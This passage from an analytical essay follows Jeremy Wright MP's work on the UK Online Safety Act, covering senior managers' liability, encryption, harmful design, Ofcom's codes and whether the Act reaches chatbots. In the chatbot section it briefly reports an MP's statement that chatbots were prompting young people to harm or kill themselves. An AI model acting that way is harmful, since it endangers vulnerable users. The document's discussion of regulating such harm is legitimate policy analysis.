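Wright expected that under new clause 2, either prosecutions would be so difficult that the threat deterred nobody, or frightened managers would remove far too much lawful material. ARTICLE 19 (2023), a free-expression organisation, also opposed the clause, as part of a wider objection to the Bill's penalties. Wright wanted a better offence, and suggested limiting it to serious or persistent breaches, or punishing managers when a company disobeyed a confirmed notice from Ofcom. A notice would make the case easier to prove, because the court would know what Ofcom had ordered and whether Ofcom thought the company had done it. He also thought companies would talk more openly to Ofcom if discussing their failings could not lead straight to a prosecution.

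By the time he spoke, the government had conceded. Cash said 51 MPs had stood firm, and Carnegie UK attributed the concession to the threat of a rebellion. In a statement that morning, printed in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2023), ministers promised to amend the Bill in the Lords. The amendment would follow a 2022 Irish law that punishes individuals for failing to comply with a notice to end a breach. Cash and Cates withdrew new clause 2 because of that promise.

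The offence that Parliament enacted works in three steps, under section 138, in the part of the Act headed *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, and section 202 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*:

1. Ofcom finds that a company has broken certain duties to protect children, or has failed to deal with child sexual abuse material. It issues a confirmation decision, a formal order that can require the company to take particular steps.
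2. The company fails to take those steps without a reasonable excuse, and so commits an offence.
3. If prosecutors prove that the offence happened with an officer's consent or connivance, or through an officer's neglect, the officer is guilty too and can go to prison for up to two years.

"Officer" here includes directors, managers and company secretaries. RPC's *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* explains that it also includes people who purport to act in such a role.

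The result is very close to Wright's second suggestion. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a company's original measures were disproportionate, because Ofcom has already made that judgement. A manager also cannot commit this offence by misjudging the balance in good faith before Ofcom has issued an order. Scully defended the offence in similar terms in September 2023, saying it tied liability to "something specific" so that companies knew what they risked.

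But the offence differs from what Wright described in two ways. He had wanted ministers to consider illegal content in general, but the offence covers only child sexual abuse. Managers can also be guilty through neglect. This was an important part of Cash and Cates's new clause 2, but in the government's January statement ministers spoke only of consent and connivance.

Ministers chose the Irish model because they might otherwise have lost a vote, and they did so before Wright recommended it in the chamber, so it would be wrong to credit him with the outcome. His doubts were already known, however, because Burrows had described them as reasonable in *Making the paper tiger roar?*, a piece in favour of punishing managers, and had hoped that a government amendment would address them. This is consistent with Wright having had some influence, but does not prove it.

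The offence partly closes the loophole of December 2022. An executive who admits everything to Ofcom can now go to prison for ignoring its order, but commits no offence under section 138 if they obey it, however much harm the company did before Ofcom stepped in. In a case like Molly Russell's, nobody would be personally liable under that section for what the company showed her before an order existed. This is the main drawback of Wright's approach, and Cates's argument about making executives act early applies fully to it. The approach does give the law an offence that prosecutors can probably use.

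Ofcom has begun to issue the necessary orders. On 31 July 2026 it published a confirmation decision that First Time Videos LLC had failed in its duties to keep children away from pornography, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

### Encrypted services

Wright's last question about Ofcom's powers, on 12 September 2023, concerned end-to-end encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, not the company carrying them. This protects users' privacy but makes child abuse material hard to find.

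Scully had opened the debate by denying any intention to weaken encryption. He said that, as a last resort, Ofcom could tell a company to make its best efforts to develop or obtain technology that would detect child abuse material, but could not require the use of technology that fell below minimum standards of accuracy. Dame Caroline Dinenage, a former minister for the Bill, said she was still "a bit confused". As she understood it, no technology yet existed that was accurate enough and also preserved privacy, and many experts thought it might be years away.

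Wright approached encryption through the ordinary safety duties. The Bill did not ban encryption, but he did not think encryption could be a "get out of jail free" card. It seemed to follow that every encrypted service must show Ofcom that it could meet its duties proportionately, with due regard for privacy. He then asked whether Ofcom would require a service that could not do so to stop using encryption, to the extent necessary to meet those duties.

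In his closing speech, Scully said that he "absolutely" agreed with two points Wright had made. Wright responded that the minister could not possibly agree with everything he had said, and asked again about encryption, offering to accept a letter if Scully could not answer immediately. According to the transcript on Streetguide, Scully replied that encrypted services were within the scope of the Bill and that companies must meet their duties "no matter what their design is".

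This answered only the first part of the question. On the second, Scully had told David Davis a few minutes earlier that Ofcom could not require platforms to weaken or remove encryption. He had also said that Ofcom could not make companies scan private messages to comply with their safety duties. If all of this is right, an encrypted service must meet its duties, but Ofcom cannot order it to give up encryption. Wright was asking about a service that could not meet its duties while it stayed encrypted, and Scully did not say what Ofcom would do about one. Ofcom might accept that the service had done all that was proportionate, in which case encryption would excuse it from part of its duties after all. Or Ofcom might fine the service until it changed its design, which is not very different from ordering it to.

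## Harmful design, new technology and AI

Encryption is one of many design choices that affect how safe a service is. Wright had argued since January 2022 that the Bill should address how services work as well as what people post on them, and that it should cover dangers nobody had yet thought of.

### Harms that nobody has listed

In his speech of 13 January 2022, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *75 Jeremy Wright debates*, Wright wanted rules specific enough to obey and flexible enough to cover new harms. A general duty lasts longer than a closed list of harms, which goes out of date, but it is harder to follow because a company can't be sure when it has done enough.

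Wright largely liked the joint committee's compromise, but it applied only to activities that the Bill defined. He noticed that the committee had proposed broader protection for children, which would also have covered content or activity not listed in law if the risk of harm was reasonably foreseeable. He wanted more of that flexibility in the rest of the Bill.

David Johnston, another Conservative, raised the example of people sending flashing images to those with photosensitive epilepsy in the hope of causing seizures. Wright thought this might already be a crime, in which case the rules on illegal content could deal with it. If it was not, he thought the Bill needed enough flexibility to cover it some other way. Parliament eventually made it a specific offence in the Act, a slow method that Wright had hoped to rely on less.

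The Act does keep an open category for children, requiring companies to consider unlisted kinds of content that present a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of them. But this category covers only content, and Wright had also backed the committee's wish to move the Bill's emphasis towards activity and systems. He thought the root of the problem was the "ordering, promoting and manipulation of content". One gloomy post about dieting may do a teenager little harm, but a feed that responds to her interest by showing her two hundred more may do much more, even if no single post is worse than the first.

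Chris Philp made a related point in July 2022. He wanted firmer rules on algorithms that promote harmful content, and did not think such rules would restrain free speech, because the right to say something does not include a right to have an algorithm promote it. This partly answers the charge of censorship, since a platform can stop recommending a post without deleting it. But on a large platform, few people may see a post that the algorithm does not recommend.

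### The benefits of being online

Wright's amendments 42 and 43, from 12 July 2022, addressed the danger that companies would protect children by shutting them out. He said the safest approach would be to prohibit children from any online activity, but that nobody would regard this as sensible. For adults, the Bill made platforms weigh safety against free speech and privacy, and he thought children's interests needed some balancing too.

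Clause 11 listed the factors for deciding whether a measure to protect children was proportionate. Amendment 42 would have added "the benefits to children's well-being" to that list. Amendment 43 would have made the same change to the online safety objectives in schedule 4, which guide Ofcom's codes. Wright told the House that he had prepared the amendments with Lego.

Under the Bill, a company deciding whether to remove chat from a children's building game would consider how dangerous the chat was and what it could afford to do about it. Under amendment 42, it would also have considered what children gained from talking to their friends. That seems right, since otherwise the company would weigh the burden on itself but not the loss to the child. But the amendment did not say how much weight the benefits should carry, and companies can always find some benefit in their own products, so they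 would have had another argument against almost any safety measure.

Parliament did not adopt the wording. Section 13 of the Act lists two factors as particularly relevant: the findings of the company's risk assessment, and the company's size and capacity. The phrase "in particular" allows for other factors, so a company or Ofcom can still consider children's well-being, but the section does not require them to.

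The question returned in 2026, when the government consulted on children's use of social media. In March an MP told Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, that local pupils wanted some restrictions but were very cautious about age-based bans. Kendall replied that the consultation had already received more than 25,000 responses, 1,700 of them from children and young people, according to Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings.

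### Features, functionalities or behaviours

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and campaigner for children's safety online, persuaded the Lords to make the Bill cover harmful design. Her amendments 17, 20, 22 and 81 added harmful "features, functionalities or behaviours" to what companies had to consider when they assessed the risks to children and acted on them. Amendment 81 dealt with search engines. The amendments reached the Commons on 12 September 2023, in the debate that Streetguide reproduces.

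Wright agreed with Kidron that a service can harm a child through the way it selects and presents content, not only through individual posts. Labour MP Alex Davies-Jones gave the example of autoplay, which automatically starts the next video and so gives children a constant supply. Vicky Ford, an MP who had once had anorexia, said the harm sometimes came from the way a service bombarded a vulnerable person with material.

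But Wright could not accept the word "behaviours". The amendments covered harmful behaviours "including those enabled or created by the design or operation of the service", so they also covered behaviours the service had not enabled or created. If some pupils use a messaging app to plan how to exclude a classmate, their behaviour is harmful, but they could have planned it in the playground. Wright thought it "a step too far" to hold a platform accountable for harmful behaviour without a clear link to something the platform had done.

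He was right about the wording, but it could easily have been fixed by deleting "including those". The amendments would then have covered only what a service's design enabled or created, as he wanted. Paul Scully objected more broadly that the amendments treated design as a source of harm in itself, whereas the Bill treated it as something that made harm more or less likely. He feared that mixing the two approaches would cause legal confusion and delay the Bill.

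The government's amendments in lieu therefore required companies to assess how design influences the risk of harm to children, including features that "affect how much children use the service". As far as Wright could tell, this covered design-related addiction, which he said many parents would recognise. Scully called Wright's work "crucial" to the compromise. Even Marcus Fysh, who wanted to narrow the Bill in other respects, welcomed the attention to algorithms and addictive features. Scully reassured him that low-risk functionalities would not need the more demanding assessment.

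The compromise included no substitute for amendments 20 and 22, and its new wording put design into the risk assessment but not into the safety duties. Wright did not think this mattered because, as he understood it, the safety duties would require a company to deal with any design risk its assessment identified.

Wright asked Scully to confirm that companies would have to reduce design risks, and that their measures would have to be proportionate and respect free speech and privacy. Scully agreed about proportionality and the duties on free speech and privacy, all of which limit what a company must do. He did not say whether a company had to reduce the risk.

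### Ofcom and section 11(6)(f)

By November 2024 Wright was worried that Ofcom read the law more narrowly than he did. He told a Westminster Hall debate on 26 November that he did not think harm to children was "all about content", and asked the minister, Feryal Clark, to consider the point and write to him. The speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Community Theatre* (2025), a list of his debates named after the unrelated one at the top.

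Wright made the argument in full when he opened a debate on 26 February 2025. He said Ofcom seemed to believe that it could act only on harms that came from viewing individual pieces of bad content. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament, he based this on his conversations with Ofcom and on its draft code for protecting children. This is therefore his understanding of Ofcom's position, not Ofcom's own statement of it.

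Wright's case rested on section 11, which lists what a company must consider when it assesses risks to children. Paragraph (e) of section 11(6) concerns designs that help adults to find and contact children, which is not a matter of content. Paragraph (f) came from the 2023 compromise and covers features that affect how much children use a service, such as autoplay. Wright thought it covered damaging behaviour that a company deliberately encourages through its design. The harms he had in mind were excessive screen time and algorithms that lead children from innocent material to "darker and darker corners of the internet".

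The second of these leads to harmful posts, so Ofcom could deal with it even if it looked only at content. Screen time is harder. Paragraph (f) covers how children's use of a service affects the risk of harm to them. This could mean that a child who watches for four hours will probably see more harmful videos than one who watches for ten minutes, or that four hours of harmless videos can damage a child who ought to be asleep.

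The paragraph's wording favours Wright's reading, because it refers to harm without limiting it to harm from content. Ofcom's reading has some support, though, because ministers had rejected Kidron's version precisely for treating design as harmful in itself. The replacement, which Wright had helped to write, can be read either way.

Clark replied that Ofcom's draft codes already contained measures on harmful algorithms, and that the government's strategic priorities put great weight on safety by design. She expected Ofcom to build on this. She did not say whether Ofcom was right about what the Act covered.

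Ofcom issued the final children's codes in April 2025, and the duties took effect that July. The codes kept the approach Clark had described when they were in draft. If a feed might recommend harmful material, the company must set its algorithm to filter the worst kinds out of children's feeds and make other harmful material less prominent. Services that allow the most harmful material must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it.

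Ofcom's rule on feeds does change how a service is designed. But it changes which posts a child sees, so a feed could comply fully and still keep the child awake until two in the morning. On screen time, Wright's criticism of the draft also applies to this rule.

### Must a measure be proven first?

Wright also objected to how Ofcom interpreted the word "proportionate". He said Ofcom believed it needed substantial evidence that a measure worked before it could recommend it as proportionate. He could not find this requirement in the Act. Section 13 refers to the level of risk and the size of the company, and schedule 4 requires the measures in a code to be clear, proportionate and technically feasible. On his reading, Ofcom should not demand something ruinously expensive for a marginal gain, but it could demand an expensive measure that made children considerably safer.

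He was particularly concerned because following a code counts as compliance. If the codes contain only proven measures, that protection could freeze safety at its current level:

1. Evidence that a measure works exists only if some company has already used it for long enough to produce results.
2. A code limited to such measures can therefore recommend only the best of current practice.
3. A company that follows the code has its legal protection. It gains no more from inventing something better, and has to pay for it.
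4. If companies stop trying new measures, nobody collects the evidence that would let Ofcom recommend them.

Wright added that some companies might drop protections they already offered because the code did not mention them. Labour's Gareth Snell wanted consistent protection on all the apps his 14-year-old daughter used. Wright sympathised but did not want a uniform approach, because he thought companies knew their own services best and he wanted them to experiment.

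The argument about incentives is convincing, though it depends on how companies behave. Because the codes are not compulsory, a company can meet its duties in another way, but it then has to defend its choice if Ofcom challenges it, so a cautious legal department will usually prefer the code. A company that cares about its reputation with parents may still do more than the code sets out.

However, Wright's own test leaves open how Ofcom should judge whether an expensive measure would make children considerably safer. Ofcom needs some reason to think it would, and the disagreement is about what kind of reason is enough. Results from a comparable service would satisfy everyone, but Wright would presumably also accept a good argument based on how the feature works. For example, if autoplay keeps children watching, it is reasonable to expect that switching it off at night would help, even if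 nobody has tested this.

Ofcom had a practical reason to be careful. Clark said it had consulted for a long time to make the codes as secure as possible against judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. Reopening them would delay protection for children. Wright, a former Attorney General, replied that making the codes safe from challenge was "an impossible task". Platforms had every incentive to sue, and he thought everybody needed to be "a tad braver". Ofcom has more to lose than a backbencher does, because a court could strike down a whole code. But if platforms will challenge the codes anyway, Ofcom gains less by keeping its demands modest.

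When Wright asked directly whether the government accepted Ofcom's interpretation of proportionality, Clark promised to write to him with the details.

Ofcom and ministers said that later versions of the codes could go further. Wright doubted that this would happen soon and predicted that the first version would stand for years. He was too pessimistic about the pace of revision. Ofcom began work on additional measures within months, and its *Online Safety* (2025) contains its statement on strengthening the codes. On 16 November 2026, in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), Ofcom announced tougher rules that require sites and apps to do more against this material. But the November rules concern illegal content, where Ofcom's powers were never in doubt, so they do not address his complaint about addictive design.

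### What Wright said about AI

Wright has said little about AI in the Commons. His clearest remarks, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2023), came on 14 June 2023 in a question to Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary. He welcomed the government's international work on AI regulation and said the lesson of the Online Safety Bill was that Parliament should regulate swiftly, rather than wait for the technology to develop and then try to "retrofit" the rules.

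Smith answered that regulation and legislation were different. The government intended to use existing regulators, which could adapt as AI changed. The distinction is fair, and using existing regulators avoids the years that a new law can take. But a regulator can adapt only within the powers that Parliament has given it, and this limit soon mattered for chatbots.

Two weeks later, on 29 June, MPs held a general debate on AI, which *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on Streetguide records in full. Wright did not speak or intervene. Matt Warman, the Conservative who opened the debate, thought existing law covered most of the problems and that Parliament should look for the loopholes. Labour's Dawn Butler wanted a digital bill of rights.

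Elsewhere Wright mentioned AI only in passing. In a March 2021 speech on online anonymity, he said proof of identity would help combat deepfakes. In February 2025, he cited the advance of AI as another reason for a parliamentary committee on digital regulation. None of these speeches discusses chatbots.

### How the Act applies to chatbots

Damian Collins told the Commons in September 2023 that nobody had discussed large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at second reading. He was fairly confident that the Bill would cope with new technologies, because its principle of regulating services through which people share things with each other would outlast particular technologies. But he admitted that MPs would not know until the new technologies arrived.

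A private conversation with a chatbot does not fit that principle, because there is no other user. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for online safety, told MPs on 12 November 2025 that the Act covers chatbots that search the live internet and those that involve engagement between users, according to proceedings reproduced by Westminster Brief. A site where people share chatbots they have made could fall into the second group. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson pointed out that these categories left out one-to-one conversations, where some of the worst harm occurs. Another MP had just said that chatbots were prompting young people to harm or kill themselves.

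Narayan did not dispute this description. He said the Secretary of State had commissioned work to find any gaps in the law and that the government would report to the House. The chair of the Commons science committee was less patient. Her committee had heard conflicting evidence from ministers and Ofcom about whether the Act covered generative AI at all, and the government had refused its request to legislate.

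The distinction is hard to defend from a child's point of view. The Act may cover a chatbot that looks up an answer on the web but not one that gives the same answer from its training. This could affect many children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) also found that two-thirds of adults use them, and that both children and adults turn to them for companionship.

Several of the changes to AI law that Kendall listed for MPs in March 2026 concerned sexual images. The government had made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, required platforms to take such images down within 48 hours, and introduced an offence banning apps that use AI to undress people in photographs. These measures do not deal with what a chatbot tells a child in private.

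Kendall also said that the Online Safety Act had taken eight years and that the government needed to move faster. She noted that MPs debate a Finance Bill every year, a point similar to David Davis's argument for an annual digital Bill. The Act is still not fully in force. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026) gives mid-2027 as the expected date, eight years after Wright's White Paper.
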